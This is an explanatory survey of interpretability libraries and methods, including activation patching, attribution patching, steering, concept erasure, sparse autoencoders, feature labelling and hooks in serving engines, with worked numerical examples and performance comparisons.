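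The main calls stayed the same for most users. `run_with_cache` still returns every activation, and `run_with_hooks` still runs the model with a replacement function attached. The residual stream entering the first layer is now named `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, though the old name still works. At release, the new loading method lacked the old options for splitting a model across several graphics cards, which matters for anyone working with large models. The old class, `HookedTransformer`, works throughout version 3, and the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

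The change most likely to surprise users concerns weight processing. The old class silently rewrote a model's weights as it loaded them, which made the internals easier to analyse without changing the predicted probabilities. One step merged the learned scaling of the normalisation layers into the weights that follow them. Another removed from the final matrix anything that raises every word's score equally. Suppose a component adds 5 to nearly every word's score and 7 to "Madrid". The softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so only the extra 2 affects the prediction. The component's measured contribution to "Madrid" is about 2 with the processed weights and 7 with the raw weights.

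Version 3 gives users the raw weights unless they call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who updates an old notebook's loading line but forgets this call will get different numbers without an error message. The logit difference between two words stays the same because the constant cancels out, but a component's contribution to one word changes, and a probe or steering vector fitted to the processed activations will no longer match the model.

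Raw weights are also safer for some models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only the few feed-forward blocks with the highest scores, and a rounding error can change which blocks it picks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the output logits of Mixtral, one such model, has a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. An error this small is negligible when the logit difference is 3, but it may matter when measuring the effect of a single neuron. The developers recommend skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

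The redesign has a drawback that the announcement does not mention. When TransformerLens used its own implementation, it was protected from changes in Hugging Face's code, such as the one in version 4.54 that broke Llama and Qwen experiments. It now runs that code, so it relies on its test suite to detect similar changes.

### NNsight and NDIF

NNsight wraps any PyTorch network, including networks that aren't language models, rather than reimplementing it. The user writes ordinary Python inside a block that begins with `model.trace(prompt)`. For the patching experiment, the user saves the output of layer 6 in a block for the Spanish prompt, then assigns it to the output of layer 6 in a block for the Italian prompt.

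In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the library first records the code inside the block as an intervention graph, a diagram of operations with two kinds of connection to the model. A getter carries a value out of the model's computation into the user's code, and a setter carries a result back in. Only when the block closes does the library join this graph to the model's computation and run them together. The joined graph can't contain a loop. For example, a user can't feed a value computed from layer 10 into layer 3 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 3.

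The current release, NNsight 0.8.4 from November 2026, uses a more direct mechanism, running the user's code in step with the real forward pass and giving it each activation when the model reaches it. Users therefore have to write their interventions in the order the model computes the activations. A feature named `.source` gives access to values inside a module that PyTorch's hooks can't reach.

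Because an experiment is a self-contained object, a user can send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) uses this to run experiments on servers that keep large models loaded. Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the experiment there, so the user needs no copy of the weights. A model as large as Llama-3.1-405B runs across many graphics cards, and each card receives the whole experiment and applies it to its own part of the model.

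Running an experiment on the servers that host the model greatly reduces network traffic. In Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, the user receives the activations, changes them on their own computer and sends them back. One layer of Llama-3.1-405B produces a vector of 16,384 numbers per token, so 32 prompts of 20 tokens take about 21 megabytes in each direction. With NDIF, the servers can patch the activations, calculate the logit differences and return only 32 numbers.

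Many people can use one loaded model on NDIF at the same time, because an intervention changes only its own run, not the stored weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model and so needs a separate copy for each researcher. NDIF is free for research, and its developers suggest testing code on a small model locally before running it on a large one.

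NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* page lists models including Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and researchers can have others loaded on demand. NDIF cannot provide this access to closed models such as Claude or GPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without releasing their weights, but that would be the companies' decision. Some practitioners also work with confidential data. A hospital that wants to study how a model handles patient notes would have to either send those notes to an outside service or install NDIF's public code on its own machines and pay for the hardware.

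### pyvene and interventions that learn

Users of pyvene, a library from Wu and colleagues at Stanford, describe an intervention in a short dictionary instead of programming it. The dictionary gives the layer, the component and the type of change, for example "layer 6, block output, replace". The user then passes in a base prompt and a source prompt, and the library copies the activations from the source prompt into the run on the base prompt. Because the description is data, users can save it with the model and share it on Hugging Face, so colleagues can rerun the same intervention.

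This format makes complicated schemes fairly short. Wu and colleagues needed about 20 lines of code to reproduce a well-known result about where GPT2-XL stores facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence and restored one internal state at a time. In another example, they took the vector for "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one for "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and inserted both into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" was then among the model's top five predictions.

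pyvene can also train an intervention. Ordinary patching swaps a whole vector, which may hold much more than the country. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for a single direction r that holds only the property of interest, and swaps just the amount along it:

new vector = b + (r·s − r·b) r

Here b is the vector in the run that the user wants to change, s is the vector from the other prompt, and r has length 1. Training starts from an arbitrary r and adjusts it until a swap from the Italian prompt makes the model answer "Rome" to the question about Spain.

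Wu and colleagues used this to compare intervention with probing. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentences such as "Sarah walked because", where the next word should be "she", and searched for the character's gender at every layer and token. A linear probe could read the gender with 100% accuracy almost everywhere, but the trained swaps changed the pronoun at far fewer places. So a model can carry information at a location without using it there for the task, and a practitioner who edits wherever a probe succeeds will often edit the wrong place.

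The size of the gap may be partly an artefact, because the experiment used only 57 names and a linear probe on vectors of thousands of numbers can separate 57 points in any way. Trained interventions can also mislead. Training selects a direction because swapping it changes the answer, but the model may never use that direction without the intervention. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that supporting complex schemes makes the library less efficient.

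### nnterp

nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that supplies the uniform names NNsight lacks. For the patching experiment, the user reads and sets `model.layers_output[6]` whichever model is loaded, and supplies a short list of names if the library doesn't recognise the architecture.

This also protects against the kind of bug that Transformers 4.54 caused. Llama's layers used to return a container whose first item was the activations for all prompts. After the change they returned the activations directly, so code that took the first item got only the first prompt's activations, with no error. nnterp's accessor always returns the activations for all prompts. Besides the checks on shapes and interventions, nnterp tests at loading that the attention weights for each token sum to 1 and that skipping layers works.

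Access to attention patterns remains fragile because Dumas looks up a variable by name in Hugging Face's code, and this lookup can break if someone renames the variable. It also requires a slower version of the attention calculation. Release 1.3.0 includes functions for steering, the logit lens and patchscopes, which patch a vector into a different prompt to see how the model describes it. It has no helpers for gradients, which Dumas lists first among the features he would like others to contribute.

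| Library | How the user specifies a patch | Models covered | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | A function attached to a uniform hook name | Over 50 architecture families | Each architecture needs an adapter |
| NNsight | Python code inside a trace block | Any PyTorch network | Names differ between models |
| pyvene | A dictionary of settings | PyTorch networks, including recurrent ones | Less efficient for complex schemes |
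| nnterp | As NNsight, with standard names | About 20 Hugging Face families | No helpers for gradients |

These libraries are now more alike than their reputations suggest. In 2025, Dumas presented nnterp as a way to avoid choosing between TransformerLens' consistent names and NNsight's faithfulness to the original models, and a few months later TransformerLens 3 offered both. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that patching took a similar amount of time in TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene on models of around 8 billion parameters. For a single open-weight model on one machine, a newcomer can reasonably pick whichever library has the better tutorials. NNsight is the clear choice for a model too large to host, and pyvene for trained interventions.

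### The logit lens

Patching takes many runs, and the logit lens takes one. It treats each layer as if it were the last and converts its residual stream into a prediction:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(x_l))

In this formula, x_l is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores. Leaving out norm is an easy mistake that distorts the probabilities. nnterp has a function for the whole calculation, while NNsight users write it in one line.

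NNsight's example applies the lens to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gets "Paris". But it reads the last layer, where the formula just gives the model's normal output. Changing the layer number to 6 or 8 shows whether the model has reached that answer before the last layer.

Even then the lens gives only a hint, as in the Northeastern course's example of translation from French into Chinese. The tuned lens, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, trains a small correction for each layer, because earlier layers may represent the same content in a form that W_U decodes incorrectly. Its readings still need an intervention to confirm them. In the capitals experiment, the lens could suggest that "Madrid" first appears around layer 8, and patching that layer would test this.

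### Attribution patching

Exact patching becomes slow when there are many candidates. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each of them takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

M is the metric, such as the logit difference, a is the activation in the corrupted run, and a′ is its value in the clean run. The gradient gives the metric's rate of change at a, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to a′.

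The logit difference often doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose that as a vector moves from its corrupted value (t = 0) to its clean value (t = 1), the logit difference follows M = −1 + t + 2t². The exact patch raises it from −1 to 2, an effect of 3 and a recovered share of 0.75, as before. The gradient at t = 0 is 1, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 1 and a share of 0.25. A user who screened with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard this component.

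Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this error to the layers after the patched component. A change in one head passes through all the later layers, and their response is strongly nonlinear. Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component itself, which was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature that causes the error and almost unrelated to it.

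Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the way:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

δ is the change a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. In the example the second derivative is 4, so the correction adds 2 and gives exactly 3. Software can compute δᵀHδ with one additional backward pass and never has to build H. When δ is large, one step can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path into several short steps and correct each. They define a reliability score as well, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example it is 2, far above the 0.3 at which they suggest distrusting an estimate.

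The estimates were compared with exact patching, using TransformerLens, on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are average errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and in the facts task it must recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
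|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on names in most models, and with five steps it cuts Llama's error by 82%. It barely helps on facts, where the error stayed above 30% in all five models tested. That is discouraging for anyone studying how a model recalls facts such as capital cities. The test may be part of the reason, because it corrupted each fact prompt with a random token, a more drastic change than swapping Spain for Italy. With sensible swaps of one entity for another, the correction cut errors by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M.

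A user who only wants a shortlist would have found most of the important heads with attribution patching on the names task in GPT-2, since its top 20 included 95% of the 20 that mattered most. It underrated head 11 in layer 4, a known part of the mechanism, ranking it 27th when exact patching ranked it 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th. A user could have spotted the problem from the head's reliability score, which was 1.32.

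However, the score gives many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Correcting one head takes a forward run and two backward passes, whereas patching it exactly takes one forward run, so someone with a list of suspicious heads might as well patch them. The reliability score also takes extra compute because it contains the same second-derivative term.

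Zhang and Wang's work is probably more useful as a reason to patch a generous shortlist exactly, including components estimated to fall just below the cutoff. In an October 2026 follow-up, Zhang, Minxing Zheng and Wang present Guided-AP, which runs a small number of exact patches, learns from them how attribution patching tends to err, and adjusts the estimates for the unpatched components.

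## Libraries for probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Patching can show that a vector at layer 8 determines an answer, but not what the vector represents. A developer with a property in mind, such as a cheerful tone, can use labelled examples to look for it in the activations, then try to strengthen or remove it. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods can suggest properties when nobody knows which ones to look for.

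### Finding a direction for tone

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model's vectors for the last token of two cheerful sentences are (3, 5) and (5, 5), and for two gloomy sentences (0, 2) and (2, 0). The cheerful vectors average (4, 5) and the gloomy ones (1, 1). Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives (3, 4), the difference-of-means direction. To score a sentence, a library takes the dot product of the sentence's vector with this direction, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The cheerful sentences score 29 and 35 and the gloomy ones 8 and 6, so a cut-off of 19.5, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates them.

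A linear probe learns its direction by trial and error:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here p is the predicted probability that the sentence is cheerful, w holds one weight for each number in the activation x, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training starts with w and b at zero, which gives every sentence a probability of 0.5, and then repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the error. If the two groups are the same size, the first adjustment moves w exactly along the difference of means. Later adjustments depend on the errors for individual sentences, which can't be seen from the group averages.

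Suppose the cheerful vectors were (4, 0) and (4, 10) and the gloomy ones (1, −4) and (1, 6), perhaps because the second number mostly tracks sentence length. The averages are the same as before, so the difference of means is still (3, 4). With the same cut-off, this direction misclassifies two of the four sentences. A probe can learn to give the second number no weight and classify all four correctly.

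That flexibility also lets a probe fit chance patterns in a small dataset, so developers should test it on sentences from a different source. A probe that passes may still detect information the model never uses, like the pronoun probe in Pythia-6.9B.

Libraries mainly help with collecting activations, since general machine-learning packages can fit the probe. pyvene has an intervention that records a vector without changing it, and users can combine it with other interventions. In one example, Wu and colleagues swap a vector at layer 8 and record the result at layer 10, so a researcher can see whether an early change affects the activations a later probe uses. Interpreto doesn't offer probes yet, though its developers plan to add them.

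### Steering and its strength

Steering uses the direction to change the model's behaviour:

x′ = x + αv

The vector v is the direction rescaled to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8), and α is the strength. With α = 2, the gloomy vector (2, 0) becomes (3.2, 1.6), and its component along the cheerful direction rises from 1.2 to 3.2. In code, a hook returns x′ instead of x, usually for every token the model generates.

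Wu and colleagues steered TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, with its learned word vectors for "happy" and "sad". They prompted it with "Once upon a time there was a" and, at each new token, added 0.3 times one of these vectors to the feed-forward output of every layer.

Steering too strongly ruins the text, and the two-number example suggests one reason. The part of (2, 0) at right angles to v has length 1.6 and might carry the topic or the grammar. Adding v doesn't change this part, but a transformer block rescales each vector before processing it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If the rescaling returns the vector to its original length of 2, the 1.6 falls to 0.89 at strength 2 and to 0.15 at strength 20, where the later layers receive almost nothing except cheerfulness.

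In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne steered Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and found that a strength of about 2 to 3 worked best, while higher values produced gibberish. Their tool chose a strength by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. These strengths can't be compared with the 0.3 used with pyvene, because the two experiments added vectors of different lengths in different places. A user has to try several strengths for each new vector and layer, and score tone and fluency separately. Whether steering works better than asking for a cheerful reply is a separate question, and running steering on a serving engine takes further work.

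### Erasing, editing and unlearning

Safety work often calls for removing something, such as a bias, an outdated fact or dangerous knowledge. Concept erasure deletes a direction from the activations:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Applying this to the first four sentences gives both groups the same average, (0.16, −0.12). A linear probe trained on the new vectors can do no better than assign every sentence a probability of 0.5. A nonlinear classifier can still separate the groups perfectly, because all four vectors now lie on one line, with the cheerful ones near the middle and the gloomy ones at the ends. EleutherAI's concept-erasure library uses LEACE, a refined formula that gives the same guarantee against linear probes while changing the activations as little as possible.

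Model editing changes the stored weights so that one fact comes out differently. Meng and colleagues' method treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table, in which a vector k for a subject such as Spain retrieves a vector Wk with information about it. In simplified form, the edit that makes k retrieve a new vector n is:

W′ = W + (n − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The edit also changes any other subject whose vector overlaps with k, the edited subject's vector. If Spain's vector is (1, 0) and Portugal's is (0.6, 0.8), Portugal receives 60% of the change meant for Spain. The full method uses statistics from many other vectors to reduce this spillover. EasyEdit, a library that collects editing methods, tests whether the model still gives the new fact when a question is reworded and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

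Unlearning aims to remove a whole body of knowledge without the full retraining that follows when developers filter the training data. A basic version fine-tunes the model on two sets of text:

L = L_retain − γ L_forget

Each term measures the model's error on one set. Minimising L keeps the error low on the text to retain and raises it on the text to forget, and γ sets the balance. OpenUnlearning collects such methods and benchmarks for them. One benchmark, TOFU, uses invented authors, so testers know the model learned about them only from the benchmark's own data.

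| Intervention | What it changes | How long it lasts | Usual check for side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, by adding a vector | While the hook is attached | Fluency at several strengths |
| Concept erasure | Activations, by removing a direction | While the hook is attached | Accuracy on other tasks |
| Model editing | A few weight matrices | Permanently | Answers about related and unrelated subjects |
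| Unlearning | Many or all weights | Permanently | Retained knowledge, general exams |

General benchmarks detect broad damage to a model but can easily miss narrow damage, such as a model that now gives the wrong capital for Portugal. After unlearning, developers should also check whether brief further training brings the knowledge back. If it does, the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

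### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

All of these methods need a target. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, and looks for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild every activation using only a few at a time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on a large collection of trained SAEs, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

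f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a list f with one value per feature, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its value and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Both b terms are learned constants.

Suppose an SAE has three features for activations of two numbers: "cheerful" with direction (0.6, 0.8), "formal" with (1, 0) and "nautical" with (0, 1). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 5 × cheerful, or as 3 × formal plus 4 × nautical. The training objective favours the shorter description:

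L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. Both descriptions have zero error, so the loss is λ for the first description and 2λ for the second.

*Latent Terms* (2026) gives the classic objective, which instead uses ‖f‖₁, the sum of the feature values. This also favours "cheerful", with a penalty of 5λ against 7λ, but training with it makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 1, the total loss is 5 when "cheerful" has its correct value of 5, but only 4.75 when the value is 4.5, because the penalty falls by 0.5 while the reconstruction error rises by only 0.25.

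Newer designs decide which features are active separately from how strong they are. In the example, an encoder that uses the same three directions gets 5, 3 and 4. JumpReLU, the design in Gemma Scope 2, sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so a threshold of 4.5 leaves only "cheerful". TopK keeps the k largest values for each token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

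To test how much information an SAE loses, developers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. McDougall and colleagues report this figure and the share of variation in the activations that the SAE does not explain, but say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

### Training an SAE or downloading one

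SAELens trains and analyses SAEs, and can load published ones. The guide to its current version 6, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU and labels the classic design "legacy". It says a user can typically train a decent SAE for a real model in hours on one A100 graphics card. Its tutorial run uses about 123 million tokens to learn 16,384 features for a tiny story-writing model, but it recommends at least 2 billion tokens for one version of JumpReLU. SAELens logs the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the number of "dead" features that never activate.

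EleutherAI's Sparsify offers fewer options. According to *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, most such libraries store activations on disk before training, while Sparsify computes them as it goes. This saves a lot of disk space, since a billion tokens of activations from a single layer of Llama 3 8B would take about 8 terabytes at half precision. However, Sparsify has to compute the activations again for every change of settings. One example command trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight graphics cards, with at most 48 GB of memory on each.

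Many users don't need to train their own SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, with versions for the chat models. The smaller SAEs have about 16,000 features and the largest about a million. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 has. SAELens loads one of these SAEs in a few lines of code. The SAE accepts any activation vector of the right length, so users can capture activations with TransformerLens, NNsight or plain PyTorch hooks.

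A published SAE fits the model and layer it was trained on, so a company that has fine-tuned Gemma 3 should first check how well the SAE reconstructs the new model's activations. The SAE may also be too narrow to capture all of the model's features. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with artificial features whose true directions are known, recommends testing SAEs that are narrower than the number of true features, because its developers expect most real SAEs to be too narrow as well. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has no such direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given fundamental SAE research a lower priority by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

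### Labelling the features

Training produces thousands of numbered but unnamed directions, or features. Delphi, another EleutherAI library, uses language models to label them. According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi first records which tokens activate each feature, ideally over at least 10 million tokens of text. It then shows a language model some of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and asks what they have in common. To test the resulting label, Delphi scores it with methods such as detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model reads the label and predicts which new sentences activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted in a sentence.

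In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The quality of the labels is a bigger problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of one Gemma-2 SAE and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activated the feature, although the feature's role was to predict the next word. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were hard to read, and one of these used 89 words where 14 would have been enough.

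They then built an agent that could test its own guesses by writing new examples and steering the model. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so 1.5 million features would cost at least $585,000. On 27 features it scored 81.6% on average, against 83.8% for Delphi. Human experts scored 67.6%, although they wrote their labels to meet the quality criteria that Delphi had failed. For one feature, an expert's label listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection. Delphi's label was only "so far" and scored 97.5%.

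Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the SAE features themselves are too messy for a short label. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, and they wrote the criteria themselves. Still, the scores clearly favour labels that a language model can apply easily, which aren't necessarily the most accurate. People who rely on a label should look at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, because the weaker ones were noisier and made up more than 98% of the total.

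Some newer methods address features that predict the next word. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Delphi, includes a score based on how changing a feature affects the output. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) presents a labelling method that also uses the words a feature makes more likely.

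### Browsing features and tracing their connections

Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia is a website where people can use published SAEs without writing code. It hosts SAEs for recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Users can search more than 50 million features by label, or enter a text and see which features it activates. Each feature has a page with its top examples and the words it promotes. Users can also steer a model from the browser. In Google DeepMind's demonstration for Gemma Scope 2, switching on "pirate" features changes a model's reply from a statement that it has no personal preferences to one that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Developers can use the same functions through an API.

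Separate features give only a partial account of an answer that takes several steps. circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released in May 2025, draws a graph of how features influence each other. It uses transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they take the input of a feed-forward block and predict its output. If attention patterns and rescaling stay fixed, the direct influence of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is a simple product:

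influence = f_i (d_i · e_j)

Here f_i is the value of the earlier feature, d_i is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and e_j is the vector with which the later feature reads the stream. If "cheerful" has the value 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later feature reads with (1, 0), the influence is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The library calculates these influences for one prompt and removes the weak ones. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a graph might show a Dallas feature activating a Texas feature, which raises the score for "Austin".

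Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that such graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. They omit whatever the transcoders fail to capture, and because attention stays fixed, they don't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Neuronpedia now also hosts graphs that include attention, from a team at Fudan University. Users can steer the features in a graph to check whether a link holds. According to Neuronpedia, version 0.3.1 works through NNsight with any model in the Transformers library, though it still needs transcoders for that model.

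### From news articles to labelled concepts

Each of these libraries does part of the job. Interpreto's concept module combines the steps in one package, and the example in *Interpreto* applies the first three to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer, run 100 news articles through the first part and record the activation for every token.
2. Fit 20 concepts to the activations. The example uses a method called semi-NMF, which approximates the table of activations A as the product of two smaller tables, A ≈ CD. Each row of D is the direction of one concept, and each row of C records how much of every concept a token contains, never less than zero.
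3. Label the concepts. GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap OpenAI model, sees text that activates each concept and writes a short description.
4. Estimate how much each concept matters, using the gradient of the model's output with respect to the concept's amount.

The first three steps take under three minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. The example omits the fourth step, which its developers consider less informative for a general overview of a text-generating model. Large sparse autoencoders can take hours.

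Of the first ten labels, five are nearly the same: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". "Market Focus" is more distinctive. A second example fits separate concepts for each category of a news classifier and includes all four steps. Labels such as "Consistent references to sports events, players, and results" match their category well, but "Concise reporting style with specific names, events, and dates" could describe almost any news story.

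Concepts could also lead a practitioner to the mismatched label numbers in *Interpreto*'s hypothetical emotion classifier, which the highlighted words could not reveal. The practitioner fits concepts for each emotion and compares their importance. The comparison suggests that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, which is a reason to check the data. In the library's example classifier, sadness is class 0 and fear is class 4, so a dataset that swapped these numbers would teach the model the wrong answers for both.

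The practitioner learns only where to look from the concepts. A table of predicted against correct labels would probably have shown the same confusion in a few seconds.

Interpreto's developers acknowledge that its concept labels depend heavily on the prompt given to the labelling model. A general prompt produces labels that don't distinguish concepts, while a detailed one can produce labels too specific to act on. When a concept makes no sense, the fault may lie with the model, the set of concepts or the labelling, and the developers know of no way to tell which. The label "Keyword Indicators", for example, could mean that the model has no clear concept there, that 20 concepts were too few and two of them merged, or that GPT-4.1-nano described a good concept badly. Trying another labelling model or fitting more concepts may produce a better label, but if neither does, the practitioner still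 doesn't know whether the model is at fault. The developers advise users to treat explanations as diagnostic evidence and confirm them with other tests, such as removing a concept from the activations to see whether the predictions change.

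## Measurements of speed and scale

The experiments described so far mostly use small models and a few short prompts, so a slow tool adds only a few seconds. But an auditor may need activations from thousands of conversations with a model a hundred times larger, and a company may want a probe to check every reply its chatbot writes. Whether work at that scale is practical depends on storage and speed.

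### How much space activations take

Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, and half precision uses two bytes per number. For a million tokens, about ten average novels, that gives:

1,000,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 GB per layer

Storing activations from all 32 layers takes about 262 GB, sixteen times as much as the model's weights. The simplest way to save space is to keep fewer activations. A probe that reads one layer at the last token of each prompt needs 8 KB per prompt, or 82 MB for 10,000 prompts.

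The logit lens can use even more memory, because a score for every word in the vocabulary takes far more space than the vector it came from. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) store the vectors while the model generates text and convert them to word scores afterwards, keeping only the top few. For 1,500 tokens and all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors take about 2 GB, or 5.9 GB with the attention and feed-forward outputs included. They report up to seven times less memory use for activations than an earlier logit-lens tool.

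### Why hooks slow a model down

A graphics card does the model's arithmetic, while the computer's main processor launches each operation. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run large models for many requests at once, avoid most of these separate launches by recording the sequence of operations in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the card replays without further instructions. An ordinary Python hook runs on the main processor, so the engine has to launch the operations one by one instead of replaying the graph. If the hook also copies activations to main memory and waits for each copy to finish, the model's computation is delayed too.

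Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, measured how much steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B slows generation. Compared with unmodified vLLM, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight, 443% with TransformerLens, and 1.2% with their own system, which builds the intervention into the recording.

Reading activations also slows a model down. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) recorded seven activations per layer in three models. They report overheads of 34% to 60% for PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% for NNsight, against 0.4% to 6.8% for their library, DMI-Lib. DMI-Lib first copies each activation to a reserved area of the graphics card's memory, which is fast, and a background process then moves it off the card while the model keeps running.

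Both teams tested their own software against other people's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had found little difference between NNsight and TransformerLens when patching, but patching a short prompt takes one pass through the model, whereas these tests generated many tokens. The slowdown matters to a company serving customers but not to a developer patching a few prompts.

Even DMI-Lib is limited by the capacity of the link between the graphics card and the rest of the computer. When Yu and colleagues recorded from all 325 available points while the model was only reading prompts, the library's overhead was 575% to 726%. Users can tell the library to skip some requests when the link is full, which cut the overhead in one test from 692% to 56%. Skipping requests is suitable for monitoring a sample of traffic but not for collecting a complete dataset.

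### How serving engines batch requests and split models

Much of a serving engine's speed comes from continuous batching. The engine chooses a new batch at every step, so a waiting request can start as soon as another finishes. It also joins the tokens of unrelated requests into one long table. If three requests contribute 5, 3 and 2 tokens, each layer receives ten rows. A hook meant to steer the second request must change only rows 6 to 8, or it will alter the answers to other requests. Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document may arrive in several pieces.

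A very large model has to be split across graphics cards, which makes its activations harder to collect. With tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every layer's weights, and the cards combine their partial results. A hook that reads a value before the cards combine it gets only one card's part. Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different groups of cards, so a user who wants activations from layers 10 and 50 may have to collect them from different machines.

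### vLLM-Lens

According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in from IBM, vLLM doesn't by itself let users read or change a model's important internal states. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released its own plug-in for this, vLLM-Lens. Alan Cooney's package page, *vLLM-lens*, describes three stages:

1. Intercept the request. The user adds an option to an ordinary vLLM call, such as a list of layers to record or a steering vector to apply. The plug-in picks out this option, attaches PyTorch hooks if they aren't already there, and sends any steering vector to the worker processes, usually one per graphics card.
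2. Apply each operation to the right rows. vLLM keeps a record of where each request's tokens begin and which request they belong to. The hook looks up the rows for the second request, say, and steers or records only those. With tensor parallelism, every card has to apply the steering because each one computes part of the answer. Only one card needs to record, since all of them hold the same residual stream once they have combined their results. The plug-in then moves the recorded activations to main memory and compresses them without loss.
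3. Return the activations with the answer. The plug-in catches the finished response, collects the matching activations from the workers and attaches them. vLLM often computes a few tokens past the point where an answer stops, so the plug-in also trims the surplus.

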